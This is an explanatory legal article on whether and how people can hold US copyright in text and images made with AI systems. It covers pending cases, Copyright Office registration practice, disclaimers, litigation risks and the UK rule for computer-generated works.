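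Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* presents Allen's lawsuit as the case that will address how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated work. But the judge could rule for the Copyright Office without saying much about prompts. The Office argues that it was justified in refusing registration solely because the picture contains more than a trivial amount of machine-generated material and Allen refused to disclaim it. It says his motion mentions the disclaimer requirement only once. Allen also refused to reveal his prompts, which makes the case a poor one for deciding whether detailed prompts can make someone an author.

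A victory for Allen might be narrow too. The Office contends that the court could order it only to reconsider the application, not to register the picture. A ruling about Midjourney as it worked in 2022 would also leave open whether prompting a language model makes someone the author of its text.

The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in *Allen v. Perlmutter* in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* case page listed no ruling in June.

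### "Current generally available technology"

The Office limited its conclusion to the systems generally available in January 2025. It left open the possibility that prompts could one day "sufficiently control expressive elements," as HHR Art Law notes. In a footnote to its brief, the Office indicated what might count when it said that the case doesn't concern newer image models, released in early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole, and the Office saw no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th.

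Ordinary chatbots already work more like the newer image models. A chatbot can use earlier drafts in the conversation, so a novelist can ask it to keep three paragraphs and end the next sentence with the word "salt." That isn't much like rolling dice. Still, the novelist chose only one word of that sentence and the model generated the rest, so being able to choose which sentence changes doesn't amount to deciding what it says.

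Better technology would address only some of the Office's points. A system that followed prompts more closely would have included the wood environment in the picture of the cat. But even a model that followed prompts perfectly would have to generate the words of a Shakespearean poem about copyright law, because the prompt doesn't supply them. The Office's conclusion about short prompts will probably hold as the technology improves, but its conclusion about very detailed prompts may not.

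Removing the randomness would not be enough to make the prompter the author either. Some software already makes a language model return the same text every time it receives the same prompt. With such software, the Office could no longer cite different outputs from identical prompts as evidence. But a novelist who can't foresee the sentence a prompt will produce hasn't chosen that sentence, even if the prompt produces it every time.

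### A character made with seven prompts

A dispute over the cartoon character Tung Tung Sahur raises the same question with more money at stake. The character, a wooden stick with a face, arms and legs that carries a baseball bat, is one of the best known in "Italian brainrot", a family of AI-generated internet characters with mock-Italian names that is popular with children. Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, a young Indonesian who goes by Noxa online, made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to court records cited in NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026).

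The character appears in *Steal a Brainrot*, a hit Roblox game. Mementum Lab, a French company that represents Noxa and other creators, asked the game's maker, Do Big Studios, to negotiate a license. Do Big instead sued Mementum in California. It argues that AI-generated characters have no human author, so nobody owns them and it owes no fee. Mementum's co-founder, Eben Jeda, says that the original creators should share in the success of their characters. Jeda also says that this character has more to it than is first apparent. The character is a kentongan, an Indonesian drum that people strike during Ramadan to wake their neighbors for the meal before the day's fast.

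The drum doesn't obviously help the copyright claim, because a walking drum with a baseball bat is an idea, and the claim depends on who decided how he looks. The law professor Mark McKenna told NPR that somebody will eventually get a copyright in an AI drawing, story or song, though he couldn't predict "how many prompts it's going to take." Under the Office's reasoning, no number is enough by itself, and seven prompts that determined the character's appearance would be better evidence of authorship than 624 that didn't.

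An Italian court has already considered a similar claim. On November 6, 2026, a judge in Genoa refused to halt sales of brainrot trading cards and other merchandise, according to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), a newsletter that draws on press reports of the order. The claimants had submitted a reconstructed ChatGPT session of about 14 minutes, with six prompts and a seventh whose result the user discarded, but the judge did not accept it as an indication of authorship. The order is provisional and applies Italian law, so it doesn't bind the court in California.

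### How much weight courts give the Office's view

The Office's 2025 report does not bind judges. Until 2024, federal courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what "author" means in the Copyright Act. They may still find the Office's reasoning persuasive.

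Courts defer more to an agency's findings of fact. When the Copyright Office refuses an application, a reviewing court asks whether the Office acted arbitrarily or lacked substantial evidence, a standard that the federal appeals court covering Colorado has called "very deferential to the agency." The Office argues that this standard applies to Allen's case because the Office only applied settled law to the facts about Midjourney.

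That is only partly convincing. It is a question of fact whether Midjourney ignores parts of a prompt, but the statute's meaning determines whether someone who specifies everything except the exact words is an author, and *Loper Bright* requires courts to interpret the statute independently. The Office also cites several decisions that deferred to it even on questions of law, but they date from 1978 to 2015, before *Loper Bright*. Its findings about an image generator in 2022 would also be weak evidence about a chatbot in a later case.

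The Office could also change its position, especially under a new Register. The Librarian of Congress appoints the Register, though a House bill, H.R. 6028, would change who does. Shira Perlmutter's hold on the post has been disputed in court. In January 2026 she was still serving, after a D.C. Circuit decision that the government had asked the Supreme Court to suspend. A Register with different views could rewrite the guidance that examiners follow, and more people might then get registrations for prompted works. But changing who appoints the Register would not change what "author" means in the statute, and a competitor could still ask a judge to rule that a registered text had no author.

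## What protection editing, arranging or adding one's own words brings

People who write with a chatbot usually do more than prompt it. They ask it to check their spelling, give it their own drafts, rewrite its output, and cut or reorder the rest. The Copyright Office accepts that people who do these things can hold rights in the finished text, though often not in all of it.

### AI as an aid

A writer who uses AI only as an aid keeps the full copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes between using AI to assist an author and using it as "a stand-in for human creativity." It says the difference depends on how a person uses the system. One company had asked it to go by the type of platform, which would work badly for chatbots because the same chatbot can correct a comma or write a chapter.

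Brainstorming also counts as assistance, as long as the writer consults the output without incorporating it. If a chatbot suggests that the lighthouse keeper is the ghost and the novelist writes the scene, the novelist owns every sentence, because the suggestion was only an idea. A program that proposes whole replacement sentences is different, because each one the novelist accepts adds machine wording to the text.

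Using an AI-generated outline can weaken a novelist's copyright. The Office mentions preliminary outlines as an acceptable use, but copyright in fiction can extend to a detailed sequence of events. If a chatbot devises forty incidents and the novelist dramatizes all of them in order, the novel arguably incorporates the outline. The novelist would own the sentences but might be unable to stop a rival from retelling the same incidents in different words.

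### Giving the model one's own work

Some people have an AI system transform something they made themselves. The Office's main example is the picture *Rose Enigma*. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The output looked three-dimensional but kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems, and the four leaves.

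Kashtanova disclaimed what the system had added, such as the lighting and the realistic lips. The Office registered the picture in March 2023, but only for the "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that was clearly perceptible in it and separable from the rest.

Ankit Sahni was less successful with *Suryast*. He had photographed a sunset over a building and used an app to repaint the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board issued its final refusal in December 2023. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026), the Board thought Sahni had supplied only three inputs and nobody could separate his contribution from the app's. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* lists the dispute among those in which the parties are now asking courts to decide when work made with AI can be copyrighted.

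The two decisions are hard to reconcile, since Kashtanova and Sahni each supplied their own picture and a short instruction. The Office explained that Kashtanova's drawing was still clearly visible in the output, while Sahni's photograph wasn't. Sahni also named the app as a co-author, whereas Kashtanova claimed only the drawing.

The Office's equivalent example for text is a novelist who uploads a first-person story and asks the model to put it in the third person. This case is easy because most of the novelist's wording survives. Translation is harder, because if a model translates the story into French, none of the English words remain, and a requirement of "unaltered" authorship would leave the novelist with no protection in the translation. But the Office also says that protection here resembles that of a derivative work (a new version of an existing work), and a human translation of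 a novel still contains the original author's expression. On that reasoning, a pirate who sells the French version infringes the copyright in the English one, even if nobody owns the French wording.

### Elisa Shupe's novel

A person who starts from the model's output instead can gain rights by changing it creatively, or by selecting and arranging pieces of it. The best-known example in text is *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel that US Army veteran Elisa Shupe wrote with ChatGPT and self-published under the name Ellen Rae. She applied to register it in October 2023 as a challenge to the Office's policy, according to The Decoder's *US Copyright Office grants partial copyright for book written with ChatGPT's help*.

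The Office told Shupe that her application didn't properly identify the AI-generated text. She could claim her own contributions if she excluded the rest, and the Office offered to make the change for her. Shupe replied that she was "unwilling to exclude any of the AI-generated material" that had helped her overcome her disabilities. The Office refused the application on October 19 because it was not "in proper form," and so did not decide whether her editing was creative.

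Shupe appealed in January 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs had rated her 100% disabled, with conditions that impaired her cognition. Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future* (2024) recounts that she compared ChatGPT to an amputee's prosthetic limb and argued that the refusal was discriminatory. She also argued that she had done much of the writing herself. According to Klemchuk's *Ai-Created Book Wins Copyright, but There's a Catch*, she described 14-hour workdays and set ChatGPT's original text beside her final version. Her lawyers said she had adjusted "almost every line in some way," sometimes changing a word or the structure of a sentence.

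The second argument was better. That same month, Shupe joined a brief in Thaler's appeal. *Brief of Legal Professors Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, Ge Chen, Adam Guttentag, Lawrence Lessig* (Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues, 2024) noted that the Americans with Disabilities Act makes employers accommodate disabled workers and urged courts to recognize AI as an accommodation. But copyright depends on who determined the words, and an accommodation concerns which tools a person may use. To show how much ChatGPT helped Shupe, a Veterans Affairs clinician wrote in a letter attached to the brief that it "translates these concepts into well-crafted language," and insisted that it expressed her authentic voice. Yet in the Office's view, somebody who supplies concepts and leaves the language to ChatGPT is not the author of that language.

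The Office registered the novel in April 2024, effective October 10, 2023, without addressing the disability argument. It credited her with the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of ChatGPT's text, but not with the text itself.

This claim is strangely small for someone who had edited nearly every sentence, because the Office's guidance allowed her to claim creative modifications too. Many of her changes were probably too minor to qualify, since swapping one word for another is rarely creative. But it would be surprising if none of her changes across an entire novel met the low threshold for creativity in *Feist*. Copyright doesn't depend on registration, so she may have owned the copyright in some rewritten sentences that the certificate doesn't cover.

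In its 2025 report, the Office said that the distinction between assisting and generating applies equally to authors with disabilities. Its example was a song by Randy Travis, a country singer whose speech has been limited since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded the song, and an AI model built from Travis's old recordings converted the performance into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing and timing. The Office registered the recording because humans had supplied the expression.

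The distinction is consistent, but it favors people with some disabilities over people with others. It protects an author who can compose sentences but can't type them, while doing much less for someone like Shupe, who wrote in *Don't Let The Copyright Fight Take Away My Ability To Create* (2024) that her difficulty was organizing words on a page.

### Thirty-five edits to a picture

Nine months after Shupe's registration, the Office accepted a similar claim for a picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, generated an image, then reworked it by "inpainting", selecting one region at a time and having the software regenerate only that region. He made about 35 edits this way to produce *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, according to IP Law Group's *A Landmark Ruling*. The Office rejected the application in August 2024 but reversed its decision after seeing a video of him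 at work.

Invoke claimed copyright only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, not in the pieces themselves. The company had a commercial interest in the result, and *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) describes the registration as partly an advertisement.

A novelist can work in much the same way. ChatGPT's canvas feature lets users highlight a passage and request changes to that passage alone. Someone who generates many alternatives, keeps a few and decides where each one goes has a claim like Keirsey's. But replacing sentences in place adds less to the claim than it might seem to, because the model wrote each new sentence to fit an existing position. The claim is stronger if the novelist also moves passages, cuts them and combines material from different drafts.

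### One paragraph, sentence by sentence

Suppose the novelist's ghost story contains this paragraph:

> (1) Her grandmother had kept the light for forty years and never once trusted the sea. (2) The lamp turned slowly overhead, throwing long shadows across the walls. (3) A cold wind rattled the panes. (4) Anna counted the footsteps up the stairs, and at ninety-one, where the stairs ended, they kept climbing. (5) Whatever it was had her grandmother's cough. (6) She held her breath and waited.

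| Sentence | How it came about | Who owns the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The novelist wrote it | The novelist |
| 2 | The model wrote it | Nobody |
| 3 | The model wrote "rattled the windows," and the novelist changed the last word | Almost certainly nobody |
| 4 | The model wrote "Anna heard footsteps on the stairs and felt afraid," and the novelist rewrote it | The novelist, apart from what remains of the model's version |
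| 5 | The novelist wrote it, and the model corrected the spelling of "cough" | The novelist |
| 6 | The model wrote it | Nobody |

A rival can reprint sentences 2, 3 and 6, separately or together. The novelist could try to claim copyright in their arrangement, but the Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements.

If the rival reprints the whole paragraph, the novelist can claim infringement of sentences 1, 4 and 5. The case would be weaker if the rival took only sentence 4, because a court might consider one sentence too little to matter, or excuse the copying as fair use, which permits limited copying for purposes such as criticism.

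The rival can also write a different scene in which footsteps continue past the top of a staircase, because copyright does not protect ideas. Repeating sentence 4 with a few synonyms would be riskier, since a close paraphrase can also copy expression.

All this assumes that the rival knows where each sentence came from, but the printed paragraph doesn't show that the novelist wrote sentence 5 and the model generated sentence 6. A cautious rival would copy neither, so the novelist may in practice have more protection than the law provides, at least until someone checks the drafts to see which sentences the novelist wrote.

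### Why an arrangement is easy to get around

Suppose the whole chapter consists of sentences like 2 and 6. The novelist picked 200 of them from a dozen drafts and put them in a new order. The novelist owns only that selection and order. *Copyright Developments in the Law* gives the similar example of an anthology editor, who can own the order of the stories but not the stories themselves.

Anyone who sells the chapter as it stands infringes the novelist's copyright. But others can take a sentence, or fifty sentences in a different order, because the novelist contributed only the selection and arrangement, which they haven't copied. The Fashion Law concluded that Shupe, who was in this position, could sue someone who replicated her book in its current form, but probably not someone who rearranged the text. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court called the copyright in a compilation of facts "thin"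 for the same reason.

Not every order qualifies, either. A novelist who sorts machine-written diary entries by date would have the same problem Rural had with its alphabetical listings. A novelist who arranges the model's paragraphs but leaves their wording unchanged can claim only the order.

Copyright in an arrangement is also worth little to a film studio, because a film of the ghost story would use its characters and events, not the order of its sentences. The novelist would have something more valuable to sell if they had devised a detailed plot without the model's help, but their claim would then be to the plot rather than the arrangement of the output.

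### How much editing is enough?

Keirsey's registration would have been hard to predict from his picture alone. In *Cheese and AI* (2025), the copyright scholar William Patry compared the initial AI image with the final one and remarked that one might see "not much difference." The changes took ten minutes, but under *Feist* the time is irrelevant, as were Shupe's 14-hour days. The resemblance between the images is more troubling, because it suggests that the Office's decision depended on the video as much as on the picture.

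The law professor Edward Lee objects to the Office's distinction between prompting and editing. In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025), he argues that inpainting is itself a form of prompting, so the only question should be whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means. The Office answers that editing tools, unlike prompts alone, let users control where individual elements go.

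That answer is reasonably convincing. Jason Allen could choose only among whole images, however many times he prompted, and the Office doesn't regard choosing a single output as creative. Keirsey combined dozens of choices in one image. But his case doesn't show where the threshold lies between three elements, which are usually too few, and his 35 edits, which were enough.

Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the report's acceptance of arrangement as a workable route to protection, but complained that some of the report's positions didn't deal adequately with the complexity of AI-generated works. A reader commenting on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office report on authorship AI* (2025) called the Office's conclusion "as useful as a bicycle is to a fish" and complained that the Office hadn't explained where the human part of a work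 begins and ends.

The Office says it has to decide case by case whether a contribution is enough, because the answer depends on the work and how someone made it. It expects courts to provide further guidance, and it has promised to update its manual. Copyright has always worked this way to some extent. For example, no statute sets how many words an editor must change in a public-domain novel to own the changes.

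This explains why the Office can't set a numerical threshold, but it could publish more examples. The report illustrates its main points about editing and human input with pictures, which are a poor guide for a novelist deciding how heavily to revise a page. The novelist can learn from Shupe's case that editing nearly every line of a book can end in a registration of the arrangement alone, but not which edits, if any, would have earned broader protection.

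Registration is possible despite the vagueness. Shupe got hers about three months after Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues predicted, in January 2024, that AI creations would never receive copyright under the Office's guidelines. By January 2025, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with each registration covering only the human contribution. Hogan Lovells expects lawsuits over how much protection registrations like Shupe's provide.

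## Registering a partly machine-written text and defending it in court

Suppose the novelist wants to register the finished ghost story, which mixes human and machine wording. In guidance that took effect on March 16, 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) told applicants to disclose AI-generated material, describe what a human contributed and exclude the rest from the claim. The Office checks very little of what applicants report, so the hard questions about a registration usually come up only when its owner sues.

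### Filling in the application

The novelist has to use the Standard Application because the cheaper Single Application is only for works in which one person created everything, and it has no field for excluding material. The Standard Application's fee goes up on January 5, 2027, according to The Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026).

In the field marked "Author Created," the novelist describes the human contribution, for example "text written by the author." A novelist who also arranged the machine-written passages creatively can claim their selection, coordination and arrangement. Under "Material Excluded," the novelist adds a disclaimer such as "some text generated by artificial intelligence." The novelist should not list the chatbot or the company behind it as an author. Applicants who aren't sure what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated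 material, and the Office will contact them. Sometimes it will reply that they don't need to disclaim anything.

A disclaimer can be very short. In its brief in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the U.S. Copyright Office gives "new artwork" and "some preexisting material" as adequate descriptions, so a novelist doesn't have to mark which sentences came from the model. The Office argues that disclaimers notify the public of what is unprotected. That works for a comic book with human text and machine-made pictures. But when a novel mixes human and machine-written sentences, readers can learn from such a disclaimer only that some sentences are free to copy, not which ones.

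The Copyright Act doesn't mention AI, so the Office relies on section 409, which lets it ask for any information bearing on "the existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright." It presents disclaimers as an old practice. Forms from 1909 already asked what was new in a version of a work, and a translator today must exclude the original novel. This is a good reason to ask about AI, but the comparison is imperfect. Anyone can look up the original novel to see what the translator excluded, while outside the ghost story, the model's sentences may exist only in the novelist's chat history.

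### How much machine text an applicant can ignore

Applicants have to exclude AI-generated material only if there is more than a de minimis (trivial) amount of it. The Office sometimes calls anything above that "appreciable". It has not set a word count or percentage for the threshold.

The Copyright Office offered a more practical test at a public webinar in June 2023, according to the law firm MSK's *AI and Copyright Law* (2023). Applicants should disclaim AI-generated material that would be copyrightable if a human had created it. A model-written sentence like "She held her breath and waited" is probably too short and ordinary to meet that test, and a single word replaced by a model certainly is. A page of machine-written description would easily meet it.

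The length of the rest of the book does not matter under this test. One machine-written page in a 400-page novel needs a disclaimer, even though it is only 0.25% of the text. *Feist* set such a low threshold for creativity that authors can more easily claim short passages of their own, but for the same reason they may have to disclaim fairly short passages written by a model.

The test is harder to apply to scattered sentences. If a chapter contains thirty unremarkable sentences by a model, each may be too slight to disclaim on its own, but together they would fill more than a page. The test as MSK reports it concerns the "specific material" that the AI created, which doesn't settle whether to count the sentences together. In May 2026, Shira Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee that the Office planned to publish more guidance on disclaimers later that year (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*,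 2026).

### What the examiner knows

The examiner sees the application, a copy of the work and any correspondence with the applicant. Applicants must certify that their information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The Office doesn't usually investigate the facts itself, and it generally believes applicants unless a statement is implausible or conflicts with its records or with public knowledge (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*).

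The Copyright Office would struggle to do so, because it receives roughly half a million applications a year and has about 450 full-time employees. Even if every employee examined applications, each would have more than 1,100 a year.

Neither the 2023 guidance nor the Office's account of how it handled Allen's application mentions detection software. This suggests that such software has no formal role, though individual examiners may have used it. When the Office suspects AI use, it asks the applicant questions. Allen's examiner first requested his prompts, then the image that Midjourney had generated and a description of his later edits. An examiner has little reason to ask about a ghost story that hasn't received the publicity Allen's picture had.

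### Zarya of the Dawn

Publicity also exposed the AI images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic book by Kris Kashtanova, the artist who later registered *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova wrote the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, then cropped them and arranged them into panels. The Office registered the comic on September 15, 2022, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram, and it became widely known as the first for an AI-generated work.

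The Office did not know about the AI-generated images when it registered the work. It learned about them from social media, according to Chauvet and Mottahed, while Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* says it learned from online press accounts. On October 28 it told Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless it received further evidence of how a human had created the work. It asked for details showing "substantial human involvement," according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023).

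In the Instagram post, Kashtanova said they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the comic. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* recounts that the Office disagreed. The application had not disclaimed the images.

Kashtanova's lawyer, Van Lindberg, argued that Midjourney was merely a tool and that Kashtanova was therefore the author of the images. Alternatively, he argued, the comic was a compilation because Kashtanova had selected and arranged its text and pictures. In January 2023, while the Office was still considering these arguments, an error in its new online records system made the registration appear canceled.

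On February 21, the Office rejected the argument about the tool and accepted the one about the compilation. It canceled the original registration and issued a narrower one. Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* quotes the new registration as covering the "text" and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text and the AI-generated artwork. In the Office's view, anyone may print a single image from the comic on a poster, but reprinting the comic requires permission.

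The penalty was mild, because Kashtanova lost only the claim to pictures that, in the Office's view, copyright had never protected. The comic was also easy to divide, because a person wrote the words and a machine made the pictures. If a chatbot had written half of the captions, the Office would have had to rely on Kashtanova to say which half.

### Correcting an earlier registration

The guidance that followed less than a month later also covers applications already filed. An applicant whose claim is pending should tell the Office's public information staff about the machine-generated material, and they add a note for the examiner. Someone who already has a registration should apply for a supplementary registration, which describes the human contribution and disclaims the machine-generated material.

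The supplementary certificate has its own number and effective date, and the original stays in the records. In a later lawsuit, the court decides which date applies. If the owner doesn't correct the record and the Office finds out, the Office may cancel the registration. Where human and machine material are mixed, the Office may instead add a note clarifying what the claim covers.

### What a registration is worth

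Without a registration or a refusal, the novelist can't sue. A registration also makes a lawsuit easier to win and potentially more lucrative.

If the novelist registers before publication or within five years after it, section 410 makes the certificate evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. A defendant must produce evidence to rebut this presumption. If the novelist registers later, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate.

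Timely registration also makes statutory damages and attorney's fees available. Statutory damages require no proof of what the owner lost, and a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To qualify for either remedy, section 412 generally requires the owner to have registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication.

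If a website posts the ghost story and costs the novelist $400 in sales, a novelist who registered late can claim only the $400 and whatever the website earned from the story. That probably wouldn't pay for a day of a lawyer's time. For many writers, whether suing makes financial sense depends on when they registered.

### A lawsuit over three paragraphs

Suppose a website operator copies three paragraphs of the ghost story, and the novelist sues. The operator admits the copying but says that a chatbot wrote the paragraphs.

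The novelist has to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original expression. The difficulty depends partly on the registration certificate. If the novelist registered the story without mentioning AI, the law presumes that the novelist wrote all of it, and the website needs evidence to the contrary. If the certificate excludes "some text generated by artificial intelligence," it doesn't show whether the exclusion covers these paragraphs, so the novelist will probably need other evidence of having written them.

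The website can look for its own evidence in discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand information from the other. It can request drafts, edit histories and chat logs, send written questions, and question the novelist under oath. It can also subpoena an editor or a co-writer. Allen could keep his prompts from the Copyright Office and accept a refusal to register the work, but a plaintiff who defies a judge's order to produce prompts can lose the case as a penalty. The novelist can ask the judge to keep the prompts confidential. A judge can also penalize the novelist for deleting them once a lawsuit is foreseeable.

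If the evidence shows that the chatbot wrote all three paragraphs and the novelist changed nothing, the website was probably free to copy them. If the novelist wrote one of the three, the claim covers only that one.

The result is less certain if no drafts survive and no testimony is decisive. The presumption should favor the novelist if the certificate doesn't mention AI, but if it contains a vague disclaimer, the novelist could lose for lack of proof, even if they wrote every word the website copied.

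### When the registration was inaccurate

If discovery reveals AI use that the novelist never disclosed, the website can also challenge the registration. Under section 411(b), courts must overlook an inaccuracy unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused the registration if it had known.

The Supreme Court interpreted the knowledge requirement in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric designer, had won a jury verdict against H&M, a clothing retailer, for copying a pattern. H&M then argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors had wrongly put 31 designs in one application. The Court held that a good-faith mistake about the law can excuse an inaccuracy, just as a mistake about the facts can. An inaccuracy can invalidate a registration only if the applicant was aware of it or "willfully blind" to it.

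This decision helps novelists who honestly misunderstood the disclosure rule. As the guidance gets older, ignorance of it becomes less believable, but the vagueness of the de minimis threshold is a better excuse. A novelist could easily have thought that a dozen lightly edited chatbot sentences were too trivial to disclose, but not that half the chapters were.

A court must ask the Register whether the Office would have refused the registration, rather than decide that itself. On June 4, 2025, for example, a federal court in California asked the Register about 22 registrations for artwork in the mobile game *Melon Sandbox*. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) responded about three months later.

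The Office's answer about undisclosed AI text is hard to predict. It refused Allen's application, and initially Elisa Shupe's, because neither would disclaim AI-generated material. The website can argue that the novelist's application had the same defect. But the Office also offered to register both applicants' human contributions, so the novelist can argue that disclosing the AI text would have led to a narrower registration, not a refusal. The website's argument fits the statute slightly better if the question is whether the Office would have accepted the application exactly as submitted, but the novelist's argument better describes what the Office does in practice.

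Courts have invalidated registrations for similar omissions. The Office's brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else created. The other creator was a person, but the reasoning would apply easily to machine-generated material.

Losing the registration doesn't end the novelist's copyright in their own sentences, and they can apply again with a proper disclaimer. But the new registration would come after the website had copied the story, so the novelist could lose statutory damages and attorney's fees. Knowingly making a false statement about a material fact in an application is also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500, though losing the damages would deter most authors more.

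### Defendants who have blamed AI

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to machine-written prose. The most relevant disputes from 2025 and 2026 concern pictures and a cartoon character.

The photographer Vedros sued a blogger for using a photograph without a license. Schonauer (2026) reports in *Legal Brief* that the blogger argued copyright should not protect the picture because AI could have created it. The court rejected this argument and ruled for Vedros without a trial. In *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For*, the law firm Reed Smith explains that the blogger's reasoning would limit copyright to works that no human or machine could recreate.

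The decision doesn't help the novelist much, because the website argues that a chatbot *did* write the paragraphs, not that it *could* have. But the same distinction limits what a defendant can prove with a demonstration. If the website prompts a chatbot and gets something very close to the novelist's paragraphs, that shows only that a machine could have written them, and a person who writes a predictable sentence is still its author.

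Do Big Studios, the game company in the dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, argues that nobody owns the character because AI generated it. But that case concerns the character's appearance, and the creator's use of AI is already public. A defendant accused of copying a novel might first have to prove that the author used AI. Allen's lawsuit doesn't involve that problem either, since he admits using Midjourney and is suing the Copyright Office, not someone who copied his picture.

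### What 7,000 registrations can show

Registrations that disclaim AI-generated material have increased quickly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *USCO Letter on AI and Copyright Initiative Update* (2024) reported well over 100 in February 2024, after the Office had examined hundreds of works containing such material. By May 2025 there were over a thousand, according to Reed Smith. Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, reported more than 6,000 on April 21, 2026, and Perlmutter told the Senate on May 12 that there were more than 7,000.

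These figures show that disclosing AI use does not prevent registration, but not how much of each work a person created, how many of the works are texts, or how much protection a court would give them. A registration can cover a human-written novel with one machine-written chapter, or only the arrangement of a machine-written novel.

They are also a poor measure of how many authors use AI. At half a million applications a year, the Office would have received about 1.6 million between the guidance and Perlmutter's testimony, so 7,000 is fewer than one in 200. In the last of those years, the share was about one in 100. Perhaps few applicants use more than a trivial amount of machine-generated material, or perhaps many use it and don't say so. The count includes only people who disclosed, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

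### Does the system reward silence?

An applicant who doesn't mention AI use will probably get a certificate covering the whole text, while one who discloses it gets a narrower certificate and may have to answer an examiner's questions first. The Copyright Office will probably never find out about undisclosed use. It discovered the AI use in Kashtanova's and Allen's work because it was in the news, so applicants who talk publicly about their methods are the most likely to be caught.

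People other than the registrant can do little about an inaccurate registration. The Office generally won't consider their requests to cancel one. *Cancelling Copyrights*, by Lauriat and Brauneis, points out that courts can cancel invalid patents and trademark registrations but not copyright registrations. It argues that the United States needs to fix a system in which copyrights are easy to register but registrations are hard to cancel. A court can still refuse to rely on an inaccurate registration in the case before it, but the registration may stay on the record and mislead others.

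The best answer to this criticism is that staying silent about AI use becomes dangerous in a lawsuit. A defendant facing $150,000 in damages has a strong reason to demand the novelist's chat logs, and the novelist would have to produce them or lie under oath. Registering the book without disclosing the machine-written sentences also doesn't give the novelist copyright in them. Registration only creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, which the defendant could use the logs to rebut.

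That deters someone who expects to sue a wealthy company. It is a much weaker deterrent for everyone else, because people often use a registration certificate without going to court. A small website that receives a threatening letter may pay a few hundred dollars without asking how the author wrote the story. Smaller disputes can also go to the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the Copyright Office that has received more than 2,000 claims. Most people who appear before it have no lawyer, and it allows less discovery than a federal court, so it is less likely to expose undisclosed AI use.

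The criticism is therefore mostly right about registration and partly right about litigation. An honest applicant can reduce the disadvantage by writing a more precise disclaimer than the Office requires. If a chatbot wrote only the tenth chapter of a novel, the author can exclude "the text of chapter 10" instead of "some text," and the certificate will then support the author's claim to the other chapters. That doesn't work for the ghost story, where sentences by the novelist and the model alternate within a paragraph.

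## How other countries decide the same question

In the United States, nobody owns a text that has no human author. British law, for now, gives ownership to the person who arranged for the text's creation, so the same text could be owned in Britain and free to copy in the United States. Chinese courts look for the user's intellectual input, Indian law treats whoever "causes the work to be created" as the author, and European Union law protects only an author's own intellectual creation.

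### Britain's rule for works with no author

In the UK, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author." The law treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" to create the work as its author, and protection lasts for 50 years. With a general-purpose AI system, that person will usually be whoever entered the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A novelist who types "Write me a ghost story" could therefore own the copyright in the resulting story without writing any of it.

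Parliament wanted the rule to encourage investment. Lord Young, the trade secretary, said it would allow "investment in artificial intelligence systems, in the future, to be made with confidence." The government also had in mind computer-generated weather maps and statistical data, which were valuable but had no clear protection. These could be expensive to produce in the 1980s. A chatbot can now write a story for almost nothing, so the original reason for the rule is much weaker.

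The rule is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of originality. Section 9(3) applies only to original works, and since 1988 British courts have adopted the European test, under which an original work reflects its author's creative choices and "personal touch." A text needs a human author to pass that test, but section 9(3) covers only texts without one, so read strictly it would protect nothing. The UK Government thinks a court is unlikely to read it that way, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect, but it admits that no case law explains what an original machine-written text would be. A judge could perhaps ask whether the text would count as original if a person had written it.

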